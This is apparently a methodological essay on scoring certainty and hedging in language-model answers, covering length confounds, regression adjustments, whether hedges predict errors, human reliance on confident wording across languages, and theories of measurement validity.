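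If two judges both favour longer answers, they will agree more than they would if length didn't affect their scores. Gemini's and GPT-5's creativity scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, the highest of any pair. A rough calculation from the figures above suggests the correlation would be about 0.78 among answers of equal length, so length doesn't explain most of their agreement. Length could matter more for certainty, where raters agree less.

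Walsh and Ivan (2026) ran a more direct test in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* by adding words to answers and scoring them again. They used 545 student answers to questions about handling difficult situations, such as a conflict between two friends leading a project. In their scorer, a language model checks each answer for relevant behaviour, and a regression combines the results into a score from 1 to 5.

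| Text added | Average words | Average score | Standardised change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Restating the scenario made the answers 77 per cent longer but left the average score almost unchanged. Copying the answer lowered the score slightly. In an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, copying raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale, with a scorer based on an older kind of language model. Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, whose scorer they tested, so an outside test would be useful.

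These results are compatible with the creativity study, because its longer answers could contain more ideas, while most of the padding here added no substance. Neither study scored stance, so neither shows how length affects judgments of certainty.

The same padding tests would work for stance scores, and we can predict some of the results. Repeating the invented creatine answer would double the hedge count from one to two but leave the density at 5 per 100 words. Adding filler, such as a 20-word restatement of the question, would leave the count at one but halve the density to 2.5 per 100 words.

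If a judge scores each assertion separately and the researcher averages the scores, adding plain facts can make an answer look more certain even though its original claims haven't changed. Suppose an answer makes two claims, with certainty scores of 0.6 and 0.8, for an average of 0.7. If the writer adds four plain facts, such as that creatine occurs in meat, and each scores 1.0, the average rises to 0.9. Recording the main claim's score separately would avoid this.

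### How researchers can adjust for length

The simplest remedy is to ask every model for answers of the same length, but models often miss the requested length. When Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, asked two versions of a model for 800-character answers, one wrote a median of 1,062 characters and the other 620. Setting a maximum controls length even less, since one model may write 140 words and another 60 under the same 150-word limit.

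Researchers who set a word limit also assume that models hedge in short answers as they do in long ones. A model that normally explains the weaknesses of the evidence may drop that explanation first when space is short. The score is then accurate for short answers but may not apply to the answers users usually get.

Cutting long answers down before scoring them is worse. Han truncated 519 long answers at sentence boundaries to match the length of short answers. The share with a hedge fell from 51.5 to 23.5 per cent, and the share with a clarifying question fell from 33.7 to 8.7 per cent. The cuts kept the openings, which tend to commit to an answer, and removed the later parts that qualify it.

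Another remedy is to compare only answers that already have similar lengths. The researcher picks a tolerance and keeps a pair if

|words in answer A − words in answer B| ≤ tolerance

Comparing only pairs of answers that match in length assumes that those pairs are typical of the rest. They may not be, because a model that usually writes at length may be brief only when the question is easy, and easy questions need fewer hedges. The method also discards data, and it leaves nothing to compare if one model always writes much more than the other.

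Regression can use all the answers. Suppose model A averages one hedge in 50-word answers and model B averages two in 400-word answers. For hedge counts, a common choice is *Poisson regression* with a length *offset*:

log(expected hedges) = *a* + *b* × model + log(words)

Here "model" is 0 for A and 1 for B. The last term, log(words), is the offset, and its coefficient is fixed at 1. B's hedge rate divided by A's is *e*^*b*, which in this example is (2 ÷ 400) ÷ (1 ÷ 50), or 0.25, so B appears to hedge a quarter as often per word as A.

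The offset assumes that doubling an answer's length doubles its hedges. The researcher can test this by estimating the coefficient instead of fixing it:

log(expected hedges) = *a* + *b* × model + *c* × log(words)

If *c* is 1, the regression is equivalent to using the offset. If *c* is 0, length makes no difference and B hedges twice as much as A. If *c* is one third, an eightfold increase in length alone would double the hedges, so the two models are equally cautious. The conclusion therefore depends on *c*, which has to be estimated by comparing longer and shorter answers from the same model. These comparisons help only if the lengths of A's and B's answers overlap. If A never exceeds 80 words and B never writes fewer than 300, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how much each would hedge at the other's length.

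Poisson regression also assumes that hedges occur independently. If they cluster, the confidence intervals will be too narrow, and negative binomial regression is a better choice because it allows for extra variation.

For judges' scores, a *mixed model* can compare answers at a chosen reference length, here 150 words, and also allow for differences between questions:

score = *a* + *b* × model + *c* × log(words ÷ 150) + question effect + error

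At 150 words the logarithm is zero, so the predicted scores are *a* for model A and *a* + *b* for model B. The question effect accounts for some questions inviting more caution than others.

This assumes that a given percentage increase in length changes the score by the same amount for both models. If it doesn't, the gap between them depends on the reference length. Suppose A's average certainty score is 70 at 100 words and falls by 5 points each time the length doubles, while B's is always 60. A scores 10 points higher than B at 100 words and the same as B at 400. The researcher should then report the gap at several lengths. Both models also need answers near each of those lengths, or the comparison is again guesswork.

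Since 2024, AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers for overall quality, has had a version that adjusts the judge's scores for length. Han cites this version as an example of removing bias from an automatic evaluator by controlling for length directly.

### When adjusting for length is wrong

All of these adjustments treat length as a confound. This makes sense if a company has trained its model to give background and examples, because the answers will then be longer for reasons unrelated to caution.

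Counting hedges per 100 words can understate how much more cautious an answer has become, because expressing caution also makes the answer longer. "Creatine improves memory" has three words, and "in two small trials, creatine seemed to improve memory" has nine. Suppose a researcher tells a model to be more careful, and it adds three caveats of 12 words each to a 100-word answer that had one hedge. If each caveat contains one hedge, the answer now has four hedges in 136 words. The number of hedges has quadrupled, but the density has risen only from 1.0 to 2.9 per 100 words.

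Controlling for length in a regression can make the distortion worse. If answers differ in length only because some contain more hedges, length will predict the number of hedges perfectly. The estimated effect of the instruction will then be zero, even though the instruction caused all the extra hedges. The regression hides the effect because length is a consequence of the hedging the researcher wants to measure.

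This complicates the length controls in the rewriting study. Belem and colleagues tested whether models' news rewrites sounded more certain only because they were shorter, using a regression that controlled for the change in length, the similarity in meaning and the model that wrote the text. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain (coefficient −0.96), but news rewriting still had an effect (0.74). If the regression was logistic, the usual type for a yes-or-no outcome, news rewriting about doubled the odds of higher certainty compared with a paraphrase that changed the length by the same amount.

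However, the regression doesn't show how much of the effect length explains. Removing "may" from a sentence makes it shorter and more certain, so the length coefficient includes some of the effect of removing hedges. If news rewrites were shorter partly because they had lost hedges, 0.74 understates the total effect of the news instruction.

Belem and colleagues also looked separately at rewrites within one word of the original's length. Among these, several models still raised the certainty of about 45 to 55 per cent of the findings they rewrote as news. That is close to Claude Haiku 4.5's rate for news rewrites of any length, so limiting the comparison to similar lengths seems to have made little difference. But whether certainty rose or fell varied a good deal between models and tasks.

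This check has a selection problem too. A rewrite that drops a hedge stays in the group only if it adds a word elsewhere, so rewrites that simply lose several hedges are missing. Still, the check shows that certainty often changes without a change in length. In one chain of paraphrases, fluid around the lungs that "could be" there became fluid that "may be present" and then fluids that "are present". Each paraphrase used stronger wording rather than just deleting a hedge.

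Whether to adjust for length also depends on what the score should measure. Extra background doesn't change the commitment encoded in a claim, so it shouldn't change a score for encoded commitment. But it may change perceived certainty, because readers may take length itself as a sign of confidence. Someone who sees three paragraphs on how creatine works may assume that the writer knows the subject and be more likely to trust the claim about memory. If so, removing the influence of length would make a score for perceived certainty less accurate.

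An experiment could test whether length affects perceived certainty by showing people the same claim with and without neutral background information and asking how certain the claim sounds. If the ratings differ, a score of perceived certainty should include the effect of length. A researcher who wants to measure only the effect of wording should still compare answers of equal length.

### Trying to separate short answers from unhedged ones

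If length and hedging are closely tied, one solution is to vary them separately. Han tried this while training a version of Qwen, an open-weight model, to write shorter and plainer Korean. In one test, the text gave too little information to answer questions about people, so the correct response was that the answer is unknown. Han measured how often the model answered anyway. Declining to answer is a way of acknowledging a limit, though this measure isn't a stance score.

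Han made four sets of 519 training answers to the same prompts and trained the model three times on each. Before training, the model answered 18.6 per cent of the questions.

| Training answers | Change in answer rate, average (percentage points) | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with hedges | −1.53 | −1.60 to −1.39 |
| Short, rewritten, few hedges | +0.82 | +0.46 to +1.34 |
| Long answers cut short | −0.49 | −0.87 to −0.01 |
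| Short, with hedges | −0.48 | −2.52 to +1.71 |

Models trained on the rewritten short answers answered more often, and those trained on the long answers answered less often. Han trained models on the cut answers to test whether shortness was responsible, but cutting had also removed more than half of the hedges. These models didn't learn to write briefly either; their median answers were about 1,300 characters long. Their results fell between those of the two original groups, an outcome Han had decided in advance to treat as inconclusive.

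Han concludes that the cause remains unresolved, even after training models on short answers that kept their hedges. These models learned to be brief, but one of the three runs raised the answer rate by 1.71 points and another lowered it by 2.52. The attempt also shows how hard it is to change only the length of an answer. A 150-character answer that keeps a clarifying question usually has to end with it, and 15.2 per cent of the short answers that kept their hedges ended with one, compared with 3.1 per cent of the rewritten ones.

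Across the study's six models trained on either the long or the rewritten short answers, median answer length and the change in answer rate correlate very strongly, at −0.965. However, the individual results don't support the conclusion that each cut in length makes a model answer more often.

| Training answers | Median length of the model's answers (characters) | Change in answer rate (percentage points) |
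|---|---|---|
| Short, rewritten | 74 | +0.46 |
| Short, rewritten | 118 | +0.65 |
| Short, rewritten | 152 | +1.34 |
| Long | 1,292 | −1.39 |
| Long | 1,293 | −1.60 |
| Long | 1,298 | −1.60 |

The six points form two clusters, separated by a gap from 152 to 1,292 characters that covers 93 per cent of the whole range. Any two groups this far apart in length and clearly different in answer rate would give a correlation near 1 or −1. The correlation therefore shows only that the groups differ, and they differ in hedging and style as well as length. Showing a dose-response relationship would require results at several lengths between 152 and 1,292 characters. Among the three short-answer models, the trend is reversed, with the largest increase in the model with the longest answers, though three points are too few to mean much.

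Han did assign lengths in a second test, which measured how often the model included required warnings in answers about investments, such as that investors may lose their principal. These warnings state specific limits, so this test comes closer to measuring stance. When it could choose its own length, the model trained on short answers included about 22 percentage points fewer of the required warnings than the original model. Han then told both models to write 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 and 800 characters, and was indistinguishable from zero at 100 and 200.

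A 100-character answer has room for a warning. At that length, a third version, trained to include the warnings, did so about 60 points more often than the original. The other two models rarely included them, and the short length alone does not explain why.

Han first tried a regression that controlled for answer length. This reversed the sign of the difference, making the model trained on short answers look better than the original. Han rejected the result because the training had shortened the answers, so controlling for length removed part of the training's effect. For the same reason, Han compared the models by requested length rather than actual length.

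Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced which of the investment answers, so these figures may be wrong. If they are right, the gap shrinks from 22 points to between 3 and 5 when both models are asked for the same length. That doesn't prove that shorter answers caused the original gap. The original gap still matters, because people who use the model without requesting a length would see fewer warnings. A study of stance should therefore report the gap both with and without a requested length.

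### When length affects two scores at once

Length can also make two largely unrelated scores correlate. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found this in tests of whether a model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. These tests need an uncertainty score and a way of grading answers, and length can affect both.

One common uncertainty score uses the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's *tokens*, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.015 for forty. The longer answer looks far less certain, although each token has the same probability in both answers.

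Some automatic graders also penalise length. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how closely an answer's words match those of a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris." The answer contains the whole reference, so its recall is 1, but only one of its nine words matches, so its precision is 1/9. The F-measure is 0.2, below the usual pass mark of 0.5, so the grader marks a correct answer wrong.

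With this score and this grader, long answers look both uncertain and wrong, so the score seems good at predicting errors even if it mostly detects length. Santilli and colleagues showed mathematically that random grading errors make comparisons of uncertainty methods noisier without favouring any method, whereas grading errors linked to the uncertainty score can change which method appears best.

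One study tested eight uncertainty scores with seven grading methods, using four models and four sets of questions. Under most grading methods that matched words or compared numerical representations of meaning, answer length predicted errors about as well as serious uncertainty methods did. When models judged the answers, length was the worst predictor. The judges' grades had almost no correlation with length, and they agreed with people (kappa of 0.80 to 0.85) about as well as people agreed with one another.

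Model judges are therefore the better choice for grading short factual answers, but they may still be unreliable for stance research. The creativity scores show that judges' ratings can depend on length in open-ended tasks. Santilli and colleagues suggest that judges may also share other biases with scores based on a model's stated uncertainty, such as sensitivity to vocabulary or writing style. The judges that marked answers down for saying "I think" showed this kind of bias.

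Length could also make a hedge count seem to predict errors, even if the model placed its hedges at random. Longer answers contain more hedges, and they may contain more errors because they make more claims. Researchers can check for this by using word count alone to predict the same errors and seeing whether the hedge count does any better.

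## Do the scores predict anything outside the text?

If a model's hedged answers are wrong about as often as its unhedged ones, even after allowing for length, the hedge count may be a bad score because it misses doubt that the model expresses in other ways. But the count may also be accurate and the model *miscalibrated*, which here means that it doesn't hedge more on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In that case, even a perfect measure of its hedging wouldn't predict its errors.

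### Telling a bad score from a miscalibrated model

Accuracy figures alone can't show which explanation is right, so the researcher also needs texts whose certainty is known in advance. The researcher can write the same claim at several levels of certainty, such as "creatine helps memory", "creatine probably helps memory" and "creatine might help memory", then check whether the score puts them in order. Some of the texts should express doubt in words that are not on the scorer's list, or a scorer that only counts listed words will pass automatically.

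| | Score predicts errors | Score doesn't predict errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Score detects the certainty set by the experimenter** | The score works, and the model's wording tracks its accuracy | The model is probably miscalibrated |
| **Score misses it** | The score probably reflects something else, such as length or difficulty | The score is bad, and the model may be miscalibrated too |

Belem and colleagues had models edit texts of this kind, namely scientific findings. Some classifiers barely detected edits that raised the certainty, so if those classifiers failed to predict a model's errors, that would be weak evidence against the model.

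Experimenters can also control how much certainty is appropriate. They can remove information needed to answer a question, give the model a known probability to describe, or have a separate program choose the hedges.

### Do hedges warn of wrong answers?

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out the name of its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of referred only to "this chief" in the reduced version. The prompt didn't include an instruction to hedge.

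Two of the researchers sorted the answers into three levels. "Hedged" answers had wording such as "I think" or "might", "qualified" answers had plain statements or mild qualifiers such as "likely", and "assertive" answers had words such as "definitely". The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and exclude refusals and requests for clarification.

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
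|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

Hedged answers were wrong considerably more often than unhedged ones. But 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed them.

Sadi and colleagues summarise this with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

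With only the two categories in the table, 22 per cent of pairs have a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged right one. In another 70 per cent, the two answers tie. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.22 + 0.70 ÷ 2, or 0.57. The published figure for the three-level code is 0.56.

The figure is so low partly because hedges are rare. Even if all 200 hedged answers had been wrong, the AUROC would have been only 0.69, because most wrong answers would still have tied with the right ones. A low AUROC can therefore mean that a model hedges in the wrong places or that it seldom hedges, so researchers should also report the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers.

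The score may also account for some of the weakness. If answers with "likely" are wrong more often than plain statements, putting both in the middle level hides a useful difference. The two coders at first agreed only moderately on these levels (kappa 0.498), then perfectly after rereading the definitions and rescoring the column. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

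The reduced questions are stronger evidence against the models. The researchers had removed information that an answer depended on, so they knew that more caution was usually appropriate. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7 per cent of cases and answered the rest. Their error rate rose from 39.1 per cent on complete questions to 52.0 per cent on reduced ones. Only 27 of the 471 answers to reduced questions, or 5.7 per cent, stated an assumed referent or noted the missing context before answering. That count came from a text search that may have missed some cases, and some reduced questions still pointed clearly to one answer. But these two problems probably do not explain why about 94 per cent of the answers had no such statement.

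Sadi and colleagues conclude that the missing information didn't change how much uncertainty the models expressed. This is true of the wrong answers, where the share with a hedge rose only from 22.3 to 27.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But the share also doubled among the right answers, from 8.2 to 16.4 per cent. Taking right and wrong answers together, it rose from about 14 to 22 per cent. The models did hedge more when information was missing, but not specifically on the answers that turned out wrong. (The comparison is imperfect because the models skipped a third of the reduced questions.)

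A request for clarification clearly expresses uncertainty, but a hedge rate based only on answers leaves it out. Such requests can also distort the accuracy figures. Both coders originally marked many of them as wrong answers, and the researchers later corrected 247 labels. Many of these replies contained wording such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", so keeping them in the data as hedged wrong answers would have made hedging look like a better predictor of error than it was.

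### What does an answer without a hedge mean?

A hedge count scores answers with no hedges as the most confident. The unhedged errors in *Wrong with Confidence* show that models don't always hedge when they are unsure, so a lack of hedges doesn't reliably indicate confidence. A separate experiment allows a more exact comparison because it also includes answers that explicitly claim confidence.

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) gave models questions along with retrieved facts that were sometimes wrong or incomplete. Each model first wrote statements about the subject from memory. A small trained program then estimated how reliable each statement was and attached a phrase to it: "I am confident" for a score of at least 0.8, "I believe" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "I am not sure, but possibly" below 0.5. The researchers prompted the models to use matching phrases for statements from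 memory in their final answers, but the models often left the phrases out.

| Wording of the model's own claim | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: claims | Qwen: share right | Llama-3.1-8B: claims | Llama: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |

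For both models, the accuracy of unmarked claims was about halfway between that of claims marked "I am confident" and claims marked "I believe". It was also close to the average for all claims, about 62 per cent for Qwen and 60 per cent for Llama, so a user could infer almost nothing from a missing marker about whether a claim was right.

A program that counts only hedges would put unmarked claims in the same top category as "confident" ones. By the table's figures, its AUROC for telling right claims from wrong ones would be about 0.55 for Qwen and 0.61 for Llama. Giving unmarked claims their own category below "confident" raises the AUROC to 0.62 and 0.63. The gain is larger for Qwen because two thirds of its claims were unmarked.

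An answer with no words that express certainty or doubt may be a well-known fact or a guess. If the certainty scale is meant to track accuracy, researchers should therefore record such answers separately instead of placing them at the top with confident claims.

This experiment also helps to separate the effect of bad scores from that of miscalibrated models. A program trained to estimate reliability supplied the phrases, so the result is not evidence that models hedge well on their own. But once the hedges were better placed, sorting the claims by wording alone produced groups with accuracies from about 28 to 80 per cent. Word matching can evidently detect useful hedges when the text contains them. That makes it more likely, though not certain, that the models' poor placement of hedges contributed to the weak result in *Wrong with Confidence*.

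### Does a marker keep its meaning?

Hedges could still be informative if a model used them in its own consistent way. Researchers have tested for this by calculating a value for each marker from the model's answers instead of assuming one.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, use accuracy:

marker confidence = right answers containing the marker ÷ all answers containing the marker

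Liu and Cohan replace accuracy with the internal confidence they estimate from repeated samples:

marker internal confidence = sum of the model's confidence in each sentence containing the marker ÷ number of those sentences

Suppose a model uses "probably" in four one-sentence answers, with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9, and two of the answers are right. The marker confidence of "probably" is then 0.5, and its marker internal confidence is 0.9. Together, the two values show that the model is too sure of its answers and that it uses "probably" when its internal confidence is high.

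Both studies calculated these values on one part of a dataset, then tested them on another part of the same dataset and on different datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest results across all models.

| | Marker confidence | Marker internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models and datasets | 7 and 7 | 13 and 11 |
| Average error, same dataset | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Average error, different dataset | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.29 |
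| Rank correlation of markers between datasets | 0.11 to 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.78 |

The two columns use different error measures, so only comparisons within a column are safe. The last figure for internal confidence covers five models and leaves out unhedged sentences. All but the small Qwen3-1.7B had correlations below 0.5.

Like marker internal confidence, marker confidence transfers much less well to a new dataset. The ranking of the markers is also unstable, so a researcher can't assume that a model's "fairly certain" is a better sign than its "probably" on every kind of question. Models also differ, so a list that gives each marker one fixed value will be wrong for many combinations of model and task.

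Liu and colleagues compared marker confidence with asking the model for a percentage. On new datasets, the percentage had a smaller error for six of the seven models, though for Mistral-7B the difference was only 0.35 percentage points. They report that markers were consistently better within a dataset, but their own results show an exception for GPT-4o, whose markers had an error of 8.55 points and whose percentages had an error of 7.56.

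Some of the change in marker confidence between datasets comes from differences in difficulty. Marker confidence was strongly correlated with the model's accuracy on each dataset (0.76 on average). If a model is right 90 per cent of the time on easy questions and 60 per cent on hard ones, the accuracy of the answers it marks "fairly certain" will probably fall too. A calibrated model would use the phrase less often on the hard questions, so that the answers it marked this way stayed equally accurate. The fall is therefore a fault in the model's wording, even if the model is equally likely to say "fairly certain" in both cases.

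Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for rarely having a marker with an accuracy below 10 per cent. This standard seems too strict, because most of their datasets consist of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. On a yes-or-no question a guess is right half the time, so a marker with 10 per cent accuracy would show that the model could identify the right answer but gave the opposite one.

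A small error can be misleading too. Gemini-3.1-Pro had some of the smallest errors for marker internal confidence, 0.08 within a dataset and 0.12 across datasets. But the values of its markers hardly differed, with a standard deviation of 8 per cent of the mean. If a model is about equally confident whatever marker it uses, almost any marker will predict its confidence well without helping a user tell a firm answer from a doubtful one. An error figure for markers should therefore come with a measure of how much their values differ.

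Both studies prompted the models to use markers, and Liu and Cohan allowed at most one per sentence. The models' spontaneous hedges could be more stable or less stable. Still, these experiments let each model define its own vocabulary, and that vocabulary changed between tasks, so a mismatch between human and model meanings can't fully explain why hedges predict so little.

### When the experimenter knows the probability

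In these tests the researchers had to estimate how certain the model should be. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, set the correct level of certainty themselves. They gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, presented as another program's repeated predictions of a flood or a cancer diagnosis. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another of seven for how uncertain the prediction was.

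The fixed phrases remove the problem of finding hedges in free text. The researchers could then measure two properties. *Consistency* is the share of pairs of repeated runs in which the model chose the same phrase. *Calibration* is based on whether the phrases follow the order of the true values:

calibration = share of pairs in the right order × penalty for unused phrases

If a model calls a 35 per cent risk "likely" and a 65 per cent risk "unlikely", that pair is in the wrong order. One version of the penalty is the square root of the share of phrases used.

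GPT-5.4 had perfect consistency for both tasks, but its calibration was 0.96 for likelihood and only 0.37 for uncertainty. Most of the other models were fairly consistent but much less well calibrated. A model can evidently repeat the same poor choice of words every time. Giving the models the underlying parameters, instead of having them work these out from the list, did not help. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in turning numbers into words.

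The conclusion is convincing for likelihood. The calibration score tests only the order of the phrases, so a model could pass even if it used "likely" for a 10 per cent risk and "very likely" for a 20 per cent risk. But the researchers also compared the phrase choices with published expert ranges. GPT-5.4's average error was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for seven other models.

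The uncertainty scores are low partly because of how they were calculated. The main analysis measured uncertainty only by a parameter that works like a sample size, but the list of probabilities given to a model shows their spread, which also depends on where they are centred. With a sample size of 50 and a peak at 5 per cent, the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. With a sample size of 150 and a peak at 45 per cent, it is about 4.0 points. If a model rates the second prediction as more uncertain, its rating matches the spread but counts as a mistake under the original score.

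When the researchers scored the same choices against the variance, a measure of spread, GPT-5.4's calibration rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.33 to 0.54. The models' words had not changed, so some of the apparent miscalibration had come from how the researchers had defined uncertainty.

The penalty for unused phrases can also lower a careful model's score. Even the widest predictions in the experiment had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, which is hardly "completely uncertain", so a careful model might never use that phrase. With the square-root penalty, a model that used only two of the seven phrases could score at most 0.53, even if it put every pair in the right order. Reporting the order and the range of phrases separately would show which one lowered the score. Adding some much wider predictions would show whether models avoid the extreme phrases even when they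 fit.

So an experimenter who knows the true quantity can still choose a bad score. But this design lets other researchers find the fault and rescore the same answers.

### Do people rely less on hedged answers?

What people do after reading an answer is a separate outcome from the answer's accuracy and the model's internal confidence. A stance score could predict readers' behavior well even if the model hedged at random.

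*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested this with difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. Participants saw the question and only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", then decided whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. The experimenters controlled how certain the opening words were. The answer's correctness couldn't influence the decision because participants never saw the answer.

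The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language. Comparing the same person's choices in both languages makes it less likely that a difference is due only to who took part, though bilingual people may not read hedges the way other speakers do.

People generally relied less on a model when it hedged, but the effect depended on the language. In French and German, people relied on weakly and moderately certain wording about as much as in English. In Japanese, they relied more than in English on answers with markers at every level of certainty, including hedges. Rathi and colleagues conclude that a hedge signals less doubt in Japanese, which would make sense because Japanese speakers use hedges more routinely.

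That explanation is plausible, but reliance also rose for Japanese answers with strong wording. Participants may have been more willing to rely on any marked answer in Japanese. The drop in reliance from a plain answer to a hedged one in the same language is a better measure of how much a hedge matters.

For GPT-4o, Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying the percentage of the time people relied on strongly worded answers by the percentage of such answers that were wrong in a separate test on exam questions.

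| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Strongly worded answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The Japanese risk is about 1.6 times the English one, but only for strongly worded answers. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42 per cent of its English answers, while most of its Japanese answers were weakly worded. If about 27 per cent of the Japanese answers were strongly worded, the risk from such answers, averaged over all answers, would be the same in both languages. A full comparison would also have to include hedged wrong answers, which Japanese readers were more willing to trust.

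An English and a Japanese answer could get the same score from translated word lists even though readers respond to them differently. Researchers who compare languages need evidence of *measurement invariance*, meaning that a given score stands for the same amount of the construct in each language.

Testing whether the scores predict reliance shows how wording affects people, but not whether a model's wording matches the accuracy of its answers. People in this experiment responded to openings with no answer attached, so it couldn't test that match. In the exam test, strong wording was some guide to accuracy for GPT-4o. Its strongly worded English answers were wrong 11 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for its answers in a baseline test. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 36 and 33 per cent, so its strong wording was no reason to trust an answer more.

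Reliance shows whether an impression of certainty affects what people do, not how strong that impression is. Someone may think "everyone over 60 should take 5 g a day" sounds very certain and still ask a doctor first, because the stakes are high or they distrust chatbots.

According to Rathi and colleagues, people tend to rely more on plain, unmarked statements than on strongly worded ones. In Pham Van and Tran's experiment, unmarked claims were less accurate than those marked as confident. The models and tasks differed, but together the results suggest that a score designed to predict reliance should put unmarked answers at or near the top of the scale, while one designed to predict accuracy should put them lower.

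## What evidence would show that a score measures stance?

A score that predicts readers' reliance and one that predicts accuracy can rank the same unmarked answer differently, so predicting well doesn't show whether either measures certainty. Psychologists have long had a similar problem, because they can't check an anxiety questionnaire against a known amount of anxiety. They have proposed several accounts of what makes a measure valid, which differ on whether the attribute has to exist but lead to much the same tests for a stance score.

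### What makes a measure valid?

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss attributes that no single observation defines. They imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if a psychologist says the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it measures academic ambition instead. Further evidence can help decide between the two interpretations, because a test of anxiety should correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, while a test of ambition should correlate with career plans.

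A *nomological network* is Cronbach and Meehl's term for the set of laws that link an attribute to other attributes and to observations. A simple network for perceived certainty might predict that the score falls when a writer adds "perhaps", and that it stays the same when the topic changes from creatine to tea but the sentence is equally firm. If such predictions keep failing, the researcher has to stop interpreting the score as perceived certainty or change the theory.

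A measure can also become more reliable than the standard first used to check it. People trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved to be more consistent than touch and to fit physical theory, so nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. A model judge could likewise become more reliable than human raters at measuring encoded commitment, since readers can misunderstand a sentence. But human raters would remain the standard for perceived certainty, because it consists of readers' impressions.

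The psychologist Samuel Messick later treated all evidence of validity as support for an interpretation of a test's scores. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) lists Messick's five sources of evidence: the test's content, the process that produces the responses, the relations among the test's items, their relations with other variables, and the consequences of interpreting the scores in a certain way. On this account, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores rather than to the test itself. A hedge count could therefore be good evidence about a writer's style but poor evidence about the writer's doubt.

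The measurement theorist Michael Kane also ties validity to interpretations and uses, and asks researchers to state every step from the score to the decision. Suppose a hospital picks the chatbot with the most hedges because it wants safe advice. The hospital is assuming that hedges show caution, that the test questions resemble its patients' questions, and that more caution makes advice safer, and it needs separate evidence for each assumption.

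In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Their *Validity and Truth* equates validity with the truth of the statement that the scores measure the attribute. Correlations may help us find out whether that statement is true, but they don't make it true.

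Kane has resisted the demand for a causal theory because causes are hard to establish. That difficulty justifies caution in claiming validity, but it is a weak objection to the definition, since a fire, for example, has a cause even when the cause is hard to find.

### Does stance have to exist?

Under the causal definition, a researcher has to say which attribute the score is meant to measure. Encoded commitment is a reasonable candidate, because "helps" and "might help" differ in their ordinary meaning. Perceived certainty exists in readers' minds. Internal confidence is less clearly a single attribute, because different ways of estimating it give different results.

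An overall stance score is the hardest case because certainty, source, scope and limits can vary separately, so there may be no single attribute that causes the total. A cost-of-living index is similar. It combines the prices of bread, rent and fuel using chosen weights, and it is useful even though no single thing called "the cost of living" sets those prices. By the causal definition, a combined stance score may not be a measurement. Messick and Kane could accept it as a summary if the researcher justified the weights for a stated use. Reporting the four parts separately avoids the dispute and gives readers more information.

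For the separate parts, researchers have good reason to aim for the causal standard. They can replace "helps" with "might help" in a text and test fairly directly whether the change in certainty changes the score. A psychologist can't similarly raise a person's anxiety by one step and leave everything else alone.

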